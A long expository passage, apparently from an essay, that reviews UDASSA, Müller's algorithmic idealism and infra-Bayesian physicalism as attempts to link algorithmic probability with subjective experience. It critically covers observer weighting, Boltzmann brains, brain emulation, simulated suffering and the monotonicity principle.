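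One argument for giving more weight to experiences on larger computers starts with a conscious program on a computer two atoms thick, which someone slices into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the thick computer counted only once, slicing it would double the weight, and it is hard to say at what point in the separation this would happen. If the thick computer already has twice as many pointers, one set for each layer, the total weight stays the same. But then shaving off one layer would be as bad for a simulated person as a 50% chance of being switched off, even though they wouldn't notice any difference.

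Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, derives predictions from the effect of location on description length. The universe shouldn't be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, because a bigger one needs longer pointers. If people ever miniaturise or greatly speed up minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves among them, unless there are enough of them to compensate. Finney called such predictions very powerful. The first is hard to check because nobody knows how small a universe could be and still produce people. Dai had argued in 1999 that assuming you were randomly selected can only explain what you already know, because knowing who you actually are supersedes that assumption.

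Finney was more worried about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. A pointer that had to specify every split would be longer than the experience, so such a universe would contribute almost nothing to our weight. Summing over pointers offsets part of this extra length. If a quantum event leaves no trace in your brain, both branches contain the same observer state. Each needs a pointer one bit longer, but together they contribute 2 × 2^(−(n+1)) = 2^(−n), the same as one n-bit pointer. The events that do shape your brain, including all the accidents of your ancestry, still lengthen the pointer. Finney also considered universes with a single history, but these would need a short program to generate their apparent randomness, and he found none of the options attractive.

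### The choice of machine, and why Dai gave the idea up

The weights depend on the universal machine, and the bound on how much description lengths can differ between machines is less reassuring here than it is for prediction. For the two experiences whose pointers differ by ten bits, a second machine whose description lengths are always within five bits of the first's could add five bits to the shorter description and remove five from the longer one, erasing the 1,024-to-1 advantage. A different encoding can have the same effect. A predictor that starts with an awkward machine can recover as data arrive, but a comparison between two single moments has no later data to correct it.

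Finney knew that someone could "cook the books" by choosing a machine on which the sofa maps easily to Einstein. In 1999 he thought Dai's version helped, because that version would probably go wrong only in a vanishingly small set of worlds. By 2005 he was less comfortable, and hoped that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious "unit" of which all others are variants. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page defends the approach differently, arguing that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other sampling assumption is bounded by an amount that depends only on the other assumption's complexity. This is a good reason to include UDASSA's weights among one's hypotheses, but it doesn't make them correct for any particular pair of observers, since the bound can easily be larger than the difference between the two observers' weights.

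Dai's reasons for abandoning this approach appear in two messages from 2007, reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In the first, a mad scientist has uploaded your brain and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and all will answer alike. If they are right, he will support your family. Across the ten equally likely universes, 91 of the 100 observers are in the one where the die landed on 0, so you should be 91% confident of 0. But saying "not 0" helps your family in nine of the ten universes. Dai would say "not 0", and concluded that decisions should depend on the measure of the outcomes they affect, not on the measure of one's own observer-moment.

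Commenters replied that both numbers can be right. You should expect to be in the universe with 0 but still bet against it, because the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy. Another commenter doubted the 91%, since specifying one of the clones takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of having many clones. The first reply seems to me enough to defend the probability against Dai's example, though it gives the probability no role in the decision.

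In a second message, Dai wrote that nobody knows what could justify choosing one universal machine over the others, and that restricting the measure to computable objects leaves out most of mathematics. Dai thought that without random sampling, no objective measure is needed, and the weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome. The choice of machine then needs no more justification than any other preference, but a preference can't explain why someone is having this experience and not another. Dai also worried that someone would program UDASSA into an AI, which would never accept that an uncomputable phenomenon existed, whatever it observed.

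## Observer states taken as fundamental

UDASSA assigns a weight to each moment of experience, but it doesn't assign a probability that one moment will lead to another. The physicist Markus Müller bases his theory on such probabilities. In *Law without law*, first circulated in 2017 and published in 2020, he starts from the question "What will I see next?" If someone sends a photon at a half-silvered mirror, physics gives a 50% chance that it will pass through. But physics has no answer to whether a dying patient will wake up in a computer after someone scans and simulates her brain. Müller wants one rule for both cases, and he takes it from Solomonoff induction.

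Müller later turned the idea into a broader framework. *Algorithmic idealism* (2025) explains it with little mathematics, and the updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), adds replies to common objections.

### The postulates

Müller's observer states resemble the encoded brain scans in UDASSA. They include memories and current observations, whether or not the observer is conscious of them. Every finite string of 0s and 1s counts as an observer state, so most don't resemble the state of any person or animal, much as most possible digital pictures show nothing recognisable.

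*Law without law* uses three postulates:

1. To have a first-person perspective is to be in some observer state at each subjective moment. Observer states correspond one-to-one with the finite binary strings.
2. An observer in state x next enters either x0 or x1. The chance of the new bit a is P(a|x) = P(xa) / P(x), where P is the universal prior for some universal machine, normalised so that the two chances sum to 1.
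3. The theory predicts only what comes out the same for every universal machine. It uses no other ingredients, such as an external world or laws of physics.

Multiplying the chances of single bits gives P(y|x), the chance that a whole string y of new bits follows x. Müller would prefer a rule for passing between any two states, including a state with less information than the last. The universal prior can't provide one because it deals only with strings that grow, so the observers in this version of the theory never forget anything.

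Müller's theory uses the same formula as Solomonoff induction, where the probability is a guess about an unknown source. In Müller's theory there is no source behind the data, and the probability is the observer's actual chance of what comes next. If P(1|x) is 0.9, an observer in state x has a 90% chance of getting a 1, whatever anyone believes. Müller gives the example of a small insect crawling over the edge of a table. It has a large chance of entering a state of falling, although it is too stupid to hold beliefs about this and may be unaware of the information in its nervous system that makes a fall likely.

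When Müller describes P as what an observer *should* believe, he means that belief ought to match a chance that exists whatever the observer believes. If P were only a good way of forming beliefs, something else, presumably a physical world, would have to determine what happened next, and the theory would add nothing about the patient.

Müller chooses this P mainly because induction works. If a program can calculate the probabilities for every physical experiment, Solomonoff induction will eventually agree with the best physical theories wherever people collect data. He extends the same rule to cases that physics doesn't cover.

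### Why a row of 1s continues

Suppose an observer's state is a row of n 1s, written 1^n. Before normalising, the chance that the next m bits are also 1s is

M(1^m | 1^n) = M(1^(n+m)) / M(1^n)

A toy machine with two kinds of program shows how this behaves. The program 0 prints 1s forever, and a program that starts with 1 copies the bits that follow. M(1^n) is then 1/2 + 2^(−(n+1)). After a single 1, the chance of another is (5/8) ÷ (3/4), or 5/6. After ten 1s, the chance of another is 2049/2050, and the chance that the next hundred bits are all 1s is about 0.999.

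On a universal machine, some program of c bits prints 1s forever, so M(1^n) never falls below 2^(−c). M(1^n) also never rises as n grows, because every program that prints n + 1 of the 1s has already printed n of them. It therefore approaches a positive limit L. The numerator and denominator of the fraction both approach L, so the fraction approaches 1. Since the numerator is never less than L, this holds for every m at once, and the chance that the row never ends also approaches 1. Normalising can only raise these chances.

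The probability of another 1 approaches 1 more slowly than on the toy machine, because a universal machine also has programs that print exactly n 1s and then a 0. Specifying n takes about K(n) bits, so the chance of a 0 after n 1s is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. This is around 1/n for most n, but much larger when n has a short description. The number 10^1000 has 3,322 binary digits, but a program can specify it in far fewer bits, so the chance of a 0 at that point is much greater than 1 in 10^1000.

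*Law without law* extends the result to any regularity a program can check, such as "at least 90% of the bits are 1s", provided that every state that passes can be followed by another that passes. If an observer's states have all passed so far, the chance that the next one passes tends to 1, and the chances of failing at each step add up to a finite total.

### How a world appears

A row of 1s is a long way from a physical universe. Müller gets closer with a theorem that he calls "inverse Solomonoff induction" in *Algorithmic Idealism*. Its proof takes a few steps:

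1. Pick any computable source μ. If μ generated an observer's bits, the predictions of P would converge to those of μ with probability 1, by Solomonoff's theorem. Call the set of infinite sequences on which this happens S.
2. In Müller's theory P generates the bits, so what matters is the chance that P gives to S.
3. P gives every finite string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, because the program for μ is one of those that contribute to P. The same inequality then holds for S.
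4. Since S has probability 1 under μ, its chance under P is at least 2^(−K(μ)).

So with at least that chance, an observer's states will come to behave as if μ were generating them, although nothing is.

Müller then considers a short program that computes μ. A machine running it starts in a simple state, reads random bits, computes extensively in its memory and occasionally adds a bit to the observer's state. An observer who wants to predict the next bit will do better to model the activity in that memory than to try to compute P, which is uncomputable. People do this when they infer from visual signals that a tiger is approaching and run. Müller identifies the running program with the observer's external world, and its simple starting state with the Big Bang. He doesn't expect observers to find tapes or grids of cells, since many kinds of computer can carry out the same computation.

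People in such a world can have complex observations even though its laws are simple. For example, a short program can turn random bits into a record of a billion coin tosses, and that record will usually take about a billion bits to describe. The program whose length is K(μ) must also specify the observer's place in the world, as UDASSA's pointer does.

The theorem shows that lawful worlds can appear without anyone assuming them, but it doesn't show that an observer should expect one. *Law without law* says that observers will see a simple, lawful world "with high probability", yet for a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the guaranteed chance is only 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301). Such tiny chances wouldn't matter if they added up to 1 over all computable worlds, but Müller doesn't know whether they do. P also averages over rules that programs can only approximate from below, and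 an observer whose bits follow one of those rules may never settle into a computable pattern. Müller assumes from then on that this convergence happens. He suggests that if observers could forget, each major memory loss would give them another chance to arrive in a lawful world.

### Other people

Suppose Alice has ended up in a lawful world and meets Bob. Two sets of probabilities apply to him. The laws of Alice's world determine the probabilities of how the information in Bob's brain will change, which Müller writes as P_3rd. The postulates determine the probabilities of what someone in Bob's state will experience next, written as P_1st. Physicists never have to separate the two, but the postulates don't guarantee that they are equal. For example, Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise while Bob himself has little chance of seeing it.

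Müller proves that the gap between P_1st and P_3rd usually closes. Alice's world is computable, so P_3rd is too, and by Solomonoff's theorem, P_1st converges to P_3rd as Bob's state grows. Bob's memories eventually hold enough evidence for universal induction to infer Alice's world, and universal induction determines what happens to Bob. The proof assumes that Bob never forgets or dies.

The argument fails if Bob's state contains much less information than it takes to describe the laws of Alice's world and his place in it. Müller first called such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie", then changed the name to "changeling", because the being Alice meets may be as conscious as anyone. His later example is Charlie, who lives in a computer simulation on your desk. If you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, the simulated Charlie will soon look astonished. But you haven't changed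 her state, and nothing in it makes a rabbit likely, so the Charlie you knew will probably go on to experience a world without one, even though the astonished Charlie on your screen remembers the same past.

You couldn't detect the switch, because P_3rd governs everything you can see her do. So the theory offers a reason to think that other people share our world, but only if we already accept the postulates. Müller denies that it is solipsistic. Every observer state exists as a mathematical object, and the number of observers is not well defined.

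If a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob, Alice will probably see him die, but under the second postulate Bob always moves on to another state. *Law without law* leaves open what he would experience, because the impact would presumably erase much of his memory and the postulates can't account for memory loss.

### Boltzmann brains

In a large enough universe, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Cosmologists call these Boltzmann brains, and some models of the universe contain far more of them than of ordinary brains. If one of these models is correct, this ratio suggests that you are probably a Boltzmann brain and are about to see something bizarre or fall apart. Since this doesn't happen, some cosmologists hope to rule those models out.

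Müller imagines a universe with one ordinary Bob in state x and 10^90 fluctuations in the same state. On his theory there is no fact about which of them Bob is, because Bob is the state x. The only open question is whether ordinary bits z or chaotic bits y will follow. The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula for P, whereas naive counting would make y about 10^90 times as likely as z.

To find out which continuation P favours, Müller compares programs that simulate the universe and read a state out of it:

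- One program follows the brain on the planet. Bob's life there is typical of what the laws of that world produce, so the program has a reasonable chance of printing x, compared with its rivals.
- Another searches for any fluctuation that looks like an observer state. It is short, but it has almost no chance of coming across x in particular.
- A third searches for a fluctuation in exactly state x. It will find one, but it has to contain a full description of x, which makes it very long.

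The first program therefore contributes most of the weight, so Bob should expect life on Earth to continue. If this is right, the fact that our lives continue normally is no evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

### Brain emulation

Whether the dying patient wakes in a simulation depends on the chance that a simulated state will follow her state at the scan. Müller thinks she has a better chance of waking in a simple simulated world than in a complicated paradise tailored to her needs. Whether the company runs the simulation makes almost no difference, because the program for that world contributes to P either way. He advises her to "be hopeful".

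In *Law without law*, Müller applies this to the worry that question-answering AI systems might simulate trillions of people and then delete them. A closed simulation receives nothing from outside except its program and some random bits. Müller concludes that starting one creates nobody, stopping it kills nobody, and even simulating torture in it harms no one, just as watching a documentary about a war doesn't hurt the soldiers. An open simulation receives other information from outside, for example because its programmers talk to the inhabitants. The best explanation of an inhabitant's state then includes the programmers, whose choices affect what the inhabitant will experience, so Müller considers torture in an open simulation a real crime.

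Acting on the conclusion about closed simulations would be reckless. If Müller is wrong about what makes experiences happen, a closed simulation of torture could be as bad as it looks, and no observation from outside would reveal the mistake.

Müller is also too optimistic about testing the theory. He argues that if it correctly predicts ordinary physics, we should trust it more about private events such as waking in a simulation. But P would agree with ordinary physics just as well if a physical world determined what happened and P were only a good method of prediction. Laboratory tests therefore can't show which interpretation is right, and the two have different implications for the patient. Müller adds that people could test some versions of the theory privately by dying, though they might forget what they were testing.

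### Choosing the machine

The choice of universal machine is a bigger problem for a law of nature than for a method of prediction, because we expect the chance of an event to have a definite value. Müller grants that no machine is the correct one, and that a suitable choice can give the next bit almost any probability. He compares his theory to the earlier move from Newton's mechanics, which determines what will happen, to quantum theory, which determines only how probable each outcome is. His own theory determines only a family of probability assignments, one for each machine. Anyone who picks a machine has to keep it, and the choice doesn't affect which regularities the theory predicts will persist in the long run.

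Using the whole family of priors makes the theory independent of how observer states are encoded. If a computable, reversible rule rewrites every state without changing its length, and rewrites the beginning of a string the same way however the string continues, then applying the rule amounts to changing the machine. The rewritten states therefore have the same family of priors as the originals.

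The rule from the emerald example qualifies, so after a row of n 1s, some machines make another 1 very likely and others make a 0 very likely. Under the third postulate, the theory therefore makes no prediction about the next bit. Müller replies to Goodman's puzzle that the ordinary regularity takes hold sooner because it is simpler, but which regularity is simpler depends on the machine.

This undermines the argument about Boltzmann brains. The limit theorems hold for every machine, but Bob wants to know what will follow one particular finite state, and a machine with a very short program for "x, then chaos" gives him the opposite answer. Choosing a machine in this way also reverses the answer for the patient. *Algorithmic Idealism* points out that specialists care about how these quantities grow and compare, and seldom about their exact values. That helps with long sequences, but not with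 a single moment. To keep his conclusions, Müller would have to exclude such machines as unnatural, which his third postulate doesn't allow.

### Physical laws, forgetting and finite states

Müller admits that he hasn't derived any law of physics, such as the law of gravity. He thinks nobody could derive one from his postulates, because it is a matter of chance which world an observer ends up in. The theory is meant to explain only why the laws are simple, computable and probabilistic.

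Müller hopes to recover some features of quantum theory. Experiments on pairs of distant particles find correlations stronger than any ordinary shared cause could produce. On one standard measure, shared causes allow at most 2 and quantum theory allows at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Müller imagines a world in which Alice runs such an experiment, but half the time she loses her latest memory and returns to her earlier state. Her future depends only on her state, so she can never discover the loss, and she experiences only the results of the remaining runs. In his example, the measure equals 4 for those runs. The mechanism can therefore exceed the limit for shared causes, but it also exceeds the quantum limit, and it relies on forgetting, which the postulates exclude.

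The main unfinished part of the theory is that it doesn't yet allow forgetting. People forget, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. Müller calls the present version preliminary, and in 2026 he was still looking for one that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems. Maguire and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because their proof about unified experience needed memories that never decay.

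Müller also assumes that a finite amount of classical information can describe a person. He argues that people function robustly, so whatever matters about them, including their experience, can't depend on very fine physical detail. He acknowledges that others disagree, citing a proposal by D'Ariano and Faggin that makes quantum states central to consciousness. Robust functioning is good evidence that small details don't affect what people do, but it is evidence about experience only if experience depends solely on functioning, which Porter denies. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller replies that the external world need not be discrete and that other versions could use other kinds of state, but his theorems are about finite strings.

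### What becomes of Dai's question

Müller changes two parts of Dai's problem. The observer no longer needs a rule for turning perceptions into bits, because the observer is the state that the bits encode. Müller also doesn't have to explain how a modelled world produces that string, because he takes the string as fundamental and treats the world as a program that accounts for it.

Müller openly sets the remaining part aside. In *Law without law*, P(y|x) depends only on the abstract information in x and y, so the theory doesn't require knowing what either state feels like. Müller compares this to a computer scientist studying the information content of a digitised painting without deciding whether the painting is beautiful. *Algorithmic Idealism* makes no predictions about whether an observer will next experience joy or be conscious at all. Müller doesn't deny that people have experiences,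 and he allows that the precise properties his theory covers may fully determine them, but he suggests leaving the details to another field.

Getting from a 90% chance of the bits y to a 90% chance of tasting coffee therefore requires a rule that connects states with experiences, which is another kind of bridge hypothesis. The unconscious information makes this rule harder to find. Two states that differ only in a buried memory might feel exactly the same, while two others that differ just as little might feel quite different, and P treats both cases as differences between strings. Müller needs the same rule for his ethics, because he labels one state of a simulated guinea pig as happy and another as suffering.

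The theory is also less first-personal than it sounds, because its formalism describes an observer from outside, as a string already given in full. Calculating P requires the observer's complete state, which observers don't know. Müller suspects that a complete self-description is impossible in principle. He describes P as what a hypothetical third party would predict if given the whole of x. Observers can still use general results, such as the persistence of regularities, or reason from the part of their state that they do know.

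Müller says we needn't settle how finely to scan a brain or where the brain ends. He even applies the theory to the Earth. Dividing a shell that reaches one kilometre above and below sea level into nanometre-wide cubes, and recording a few bits about the material in each, gives an observer state. The left half of an animal's brain also has one. With enough data, the probabilities for all such states agree with physics, so the choice between them hardly affects ordinary predictions. But the choice matters to Dai's question, because a coffee drinker's brain, the left half of that brain and the planet all have different observer states, and Müller's postulates don't determine which of them includes the taste of the coffee.

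## Perception as a fact about which programs the universe runs

Müller starts from an observer's state and tries to recover a world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead starts from hypotheses about a universe in which nobody's perceptions have a special place, and the agent must then find itself there. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, offer it as a theory of naturalized induction, a task that Bensinger and Soares had described but not formally solved. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, gave a less technical account in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

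### What an input channel costs

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses need bridge rules as well as laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel suspect that the bridge rules take more bits to describe than the laws. In UDASSA, these bits help determine the weight of an experience. Kosoy takes them as a sign that something has gone wrong, because the reason for preferring simple hypotheses was that the laws of nature seem simple.

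Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The robot might consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, after which the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes a new value. The robot has to take this hypothesis seriously, because "every pixel is black" is a very simple event in its data, so the extra clause adds only a few bits. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because a camera is a complicated object and no fundamental law would mention one.

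Long bridge rules also make simulations look too likely. If beings in another universe ran the robot's program and stored its inputs somewhere easy to describe, a hypothesis that placed the robot in their simulation might be a hundred bits shorter than the true one. It would then get 2^100 times as much weight, and those beings could control what the robot expected to see next.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

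Kosoy and Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world, as is the case for any agent that is part of that world. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It finds the highest expected loss across the set for each course of action, then picks the action with the lowest such loss.

In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a rule, but the learner has no idea what governs the odd-numbered bits. An ordinary Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If two thirds of them are actually 0, according to Kosoy, this mistake can also stop the learner from settling on the right rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can state a rule for the even bits and allow every possible distribution for the odd ones. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian.

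### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel apply Knightian uncertainty to mathematics. They define a computational universe as an assignment of an output to every program in a finite list. For ten programs that each print one bit, there are 2^10 = 1,024 assignments. If all ten programs eventually finish, exactly one assignment is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which. A program that never finishes gets an imaginary output, which is harmless because nothing in the world can contradict it. The set of all these assignments is Γ.

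Each hypothesis also comes with a set Φ of possible physical histories. One hypothesis might describe them in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls. The hypothesis is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical history. Because the belief is about pairs, the agent can connect computations to physical events. For example, someone who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the answer or which number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match.

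### The bridge transform, with one program and one lamp

By Kosoy's definition, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The bridge transform turns this definition into a calculation by adding a third item, α, to the pairs (y, x). α is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts.

A simple example is a world with one program, which prints 0 or 1, and one physical object, a lamp that is on or off. Here y is the program's output, x is the lamp's state, and α is the set of outputs that the lamp's state leaves open. If α contains only 0, the lamp's state determines the output, so the program is running. If α contains both 0 and 1, the program isn't running. A triple (y, α, x) passes the test if y belongs to α and the hypothesis permits every output in α together with x, so that replacing y with another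 output in α doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

Two hypotheses relate a lamp to the output without assigning the output a probability. Under the copying-lamp hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and under the dead-lamp hypothesis, it is always off. Both rule out a lit lamp with an output of 0, so the table omits that combination.

| Output | Lamp | Outputs left open | Copying lamp | Dead lamp |
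|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | only 0 | passes | passes |
| 0 | off | 0 and 1 | fails | passes |
| 1 | on | only 1 | passes | fails |
| 1 | on | 0 and 1 | fails | fails |
| 1 | off | only 1 | fails | passes |
| 1 | off | 0 and 1 | fails | passes |

With the copying lamp, every triple that passes has only one possible output, so the program is certainly running. With the dead lamp, triples pass whether or not the program is running. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

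When a hypothesis includes probabilities, the test applies to whole assignments of probability to triples. It uses a rule to change the outputs, leaves α and the lamp as they are, and discards any probability that lands on an output outside α. An assignment passes if the hypothesis permits the result for every such rule. Discarding can leave a total below 1, so Kosoy and Appel allow assignments that sum to less than 1.

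Suppose the lamp matches the output 90% of the time. The largest probability the transform allows for "not running" is the overlap between the lamp's behaviour under the two outputs:

min(0.9, 0.1) + min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.2

So the program runs with a probability of at least 0.8. This makes sense because the lamp behaves just like one that copies the output 80% of the time and otherwise follows a coin toss.

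A lamp that was on exactly when the output was 0 would also run the program. So on the physical side, any reliable difference is enough, and nobody has to specify which state of the lamp stands for which symbol.

### Why ordinary probability fails

A reader asked whether the theory would work with ordinary probabilities. Kosoy replied that the transform would then imply that, "more or less, all programs are always running". To see why, take the dead lamp and suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2. Let q be the probability that both outputs are open, r₀ the probability that only 0 is open, and r₁ the probability that only 1 is.

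Now apply the rule "change every output to 0". The probability of 0 becomes q + r₀, which can't be more than the 1/2 that the hypothesis gives it. Changing every output to 1 shows that q + r₁ can't be more than 1/2 either. Adding the two gives 2q + r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1. But if q, r₀ and r₁ sum to 1, this means q = 0. The program has to be running, although the lamp is dead. (Assignments that sum to less than 1 still leave some room for it not to run.)

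The agent errs by being too definite about arithmetic. To ask whether the lamp depends on the output, it has to imagine a different output, but a fixed probability of 1/2 rules out a world where the output is always 0. An agent that is certain of the output has the same problem. Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

### Seeing a red room

The agent's own program, G, is also on the list. It takes a history of observations and actions as input and prints the next action. Kosoy assumes that the agent knows its own source code, which a program can obtain by quining.

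To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two possibilities. In one, G responds to the input "red room" by raising the left hand, and in the other by raising the right. If the physical world differs between them, the universe runs G on that input, which for Kosoy is the same as the agent seeing a red room. The hypothesis contains no rule about cameras. It also needs no special rule for anvils, because once an anvil has destroyed the machine, nothing physical depends on what G would do next.

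Kosoy and Appel claim that the towel problem goes away too, since a law that singled out the agent's black pixels would need to describe the agent's program. But this adds little to the law's length if the program is short. They also haven't shown that the total description gets shorter. A hypothesis must still connect the outputs of G with physical events, and specifying those connections takes bits. Kosoy told Filan that the agent starts with a simplicity prior over all possible connections and learns the right one from evidence. But she and Appel left that prior undefined, and defining it will presumably require a universal machine, with the difficulties that brings.

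Defenders of AIXI had argued that it could learn any fact about its own hardware. Kosoy and Appel reply that a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI has no finite source code because it is uncomputable. Kosoy later conceded that a Cartesian agent with a powerful enough computer might discover physicalism.

In this theory, the universe either runs G on a given input or it doesn't, and there is no number of copies to count. Finney and Dai had thought that a mind running on two computers should count twice. Kosoy concludes that there is no answer to whether it still counts twice when the two servers stand in the same room, or when one server calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays. The universe can still run G on both "red room" and "green room", and then the agent sees both, in different branches of its history.

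Somebody could create false memories by running G on an invented past. An agent that allowed for this could never trust its memory and so could never learn anything. Kosoy and Appel therefore tentatively propose that the agent take responsibility only for histories in which the universe also ran G on every earlier stage. Sleep and anaesthesia don't break such a history, because the sequence of inputs resumes where it stopped.

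### The monotonicity problem

Because the transform can't rule out that a program is running, an agent that prefers the program not to run may have no reason to avoid running it. Suppose the program in the toy world simulates a person in agony, and an agent assigns a loss of 20 to worlds where the program runs and 10 to worlds where it doesn't. The agent can build either the copying lamp or the dead one. The copying lamp certainly runs the program, so its loss is 20. With the dead lamp the program might still be running, and the agent goes by the worst case, so the loss is also 20. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid building the copying lamp, even though it causes the agony.

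If the program simulates a happy person and running it has a loss of 5, the copying lamp has a loss of 5 and the dead lamp has a loss of 10, so the agent builds the copying lamp. The agent can therefore act on a wish for a program to run, but never on a wish for a program not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent that obeys it must regard death as the worst outcome. For an agent that cares about the whole universe, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and adding a world never makes things worse.

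Kosoy justified the principle to Filan by saying that any description of the universe might be a rough version of a more detailed one, and that the details might involve further programs. For all anyone knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes "lots of suffering humans". This is a good reason never to be certain that a program isn't running, but a poor reason to act as if it is. Most people would assign hidden sufferers a tiny probability and carry on as before, but an agent with Knightian uncertainty about them can't assign that probability.

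A commenter under *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could describe them. Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." The post suggests that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who seem to prefer death may really be giving some probability to an afterlife. It also suggests that perhaps we should accept the principle, odd as it is. Another commenter favoured something like this last option, suggesting that the wish not to exist is a side effect of how evolution trained our ancestors to avoid severe harm. A year after the post, Kosoy still considered the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

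### The 2025 revision

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) replaces the bridge transform with a more conservative one. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The new transform starts from the assignments in the old one that leave as much open as possible, meaning those in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. It then adds only what consistency requires.

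This change lets agents want programs not to run. For the dead lamp, it removes the triples with a single open output, so the program definitely isn't running. The loss from the dead lamp falls to 10 while the loss from the copying lamp stays at 20, and the agent no longer builds the machine that causes the agony.

The drawback appears when the agent learns more, for example that the program's output is 0. The hypothesis now permits only one pair, an output of 0 with the lamp off, and the only triple that passes has just 0 open, so the agent concludes that the program is running. Before the discovery it was sure that the program wasn't running, and the lamp has been off throughout. With the old transform, better information could only narrow down the possibilities. Ogren gives essentially this counterexample in a footnote, and notes that in its earlier verdict the agent confidently denies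 any connection between computations and physics.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, but they called it a cheap way out and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether they were right, because the theory has no results about learning, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap. The revision also calls into question *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the original theory to physics and describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". According to Ogren, several of the paper's proofs rely on the monotonicity principle.

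### If being run is all there is to existing

Ogren defines the underlying philosophy as the view that something exists if and only if the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. One example is the question of how a program that describes all your neurons would respond to the sensory inputs of a passionate kiss in a thunderstorm. If the physical facts settle the exact answer, the universe has run that program on those inputs, which in plain language means you have been kissed. Ogren adds that no one needs to have experienced kissing you.

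The taste of coffee works the same way. If the universe runs the drinker's program on the right inputs, the tasting has happened, and no further fact could be missing. Kosoy concludes that a thing and a simulation of it don't differ in any way that matters. An agent that wants paperclips should be just as content with a simulation of them. She told Filan that people may find this objectionable, or liberating because they no longer need to ask whether they are in a simulation.

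Porter would say that this changes the subject, and the formalism contains no answer to that objection. Its facts concern which programs run and what they output, so they are causal facts of the kind he thought insufficient. The theory does complicate his example of a learner with a perfect causal model of someone in pain. Ogren points out that you can know a kiss would be unpleasant without running the whole computation, but knowing the exact response requires running it. So if the learner's model is complete, the pain exists, perhaps inside the learner's own hardware, though the learner may still not know what the pain feels like.

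The test for running a program is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends only on outputs. Ogren says that 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid are enough to instantiate the sum 7 × 9. Now suppose a friend knows you well enough to reliably write down which hand you would raise in a red room. What they write depends on your program's output for that input, so by the same standard the universe has run you on "red room" and you have seen a red room, even if you were never in one. Kosoy and Appel accept something close to this when they say that a selfish agent can suffer a loss in a situation that somebody merely simulates. A defender could add to the list programs that report every intermediate state of your brain, since your friend's note wouldn't determine their outputs. But then someone has to decide how much detail an experience needs, and the two researchers who wanted to record a minute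 of someone's life disagreed about this.

Whether a program is running also seems to depend on how the agent organises its beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a lamp copies the program's output or inverts it. Either lamp would run the program. But if the agent merges the two possibilities into one hypothesis, the lamp looks like a coin toss whatever the output is, and the program may not be running. Kosoy and Appel keep such hypotheses separate, which avoids the problem in their calculations. They also ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs run, since any claim a hypothesis includes about a program automatically counts as physically settled. They tentatively answer that once an agent has learned the hypothesis, the agent's knowledge is part of the physical world. That may be enough for making decisions, but it is not enough if running a program is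 what makes someone's pain exist, because the pain shouldn't depend on how an observer arranges their hypotheses.

There has been little outside criticism of the theory, partly because many readers found the mathematics too difficult. One commenter who worked through it asked what the physical states contribute, since the calculation discards them before it evaluates any loss. Kosoy replied that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them, though not without the bridge transform. The result would be an unusual kind of physicalism in which only computations and their outputs exist. It could accommodate the idea that experience is a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field only as a claim about which programs the field runs.

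Kosoy and Appel come closest to discussing subjective experience when they try to explain why humans violate the monotonicity principle. They suggest that a physicalist hypothesis may need an added "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience. Someone about to enter a room might know that the universe will run them on both red and green and still want to know which colour they will see, but according to the current theory there is nothing more to know.

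For Dai's purposes, the theory removes the rule that finds a camera in the physical world but keeps the alphabet of observations. Kosoy and Appel fix this finite set in advance, as Hutter did for AIXI, and G receives "red room" as one of its symbols. An engineer can look up which symbols a robot's program accepts, but people don't know their own source code, and the theory gives them no way to work out which input to their program is the taste of coffee.

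## Qualia as the product of a system modelling itself

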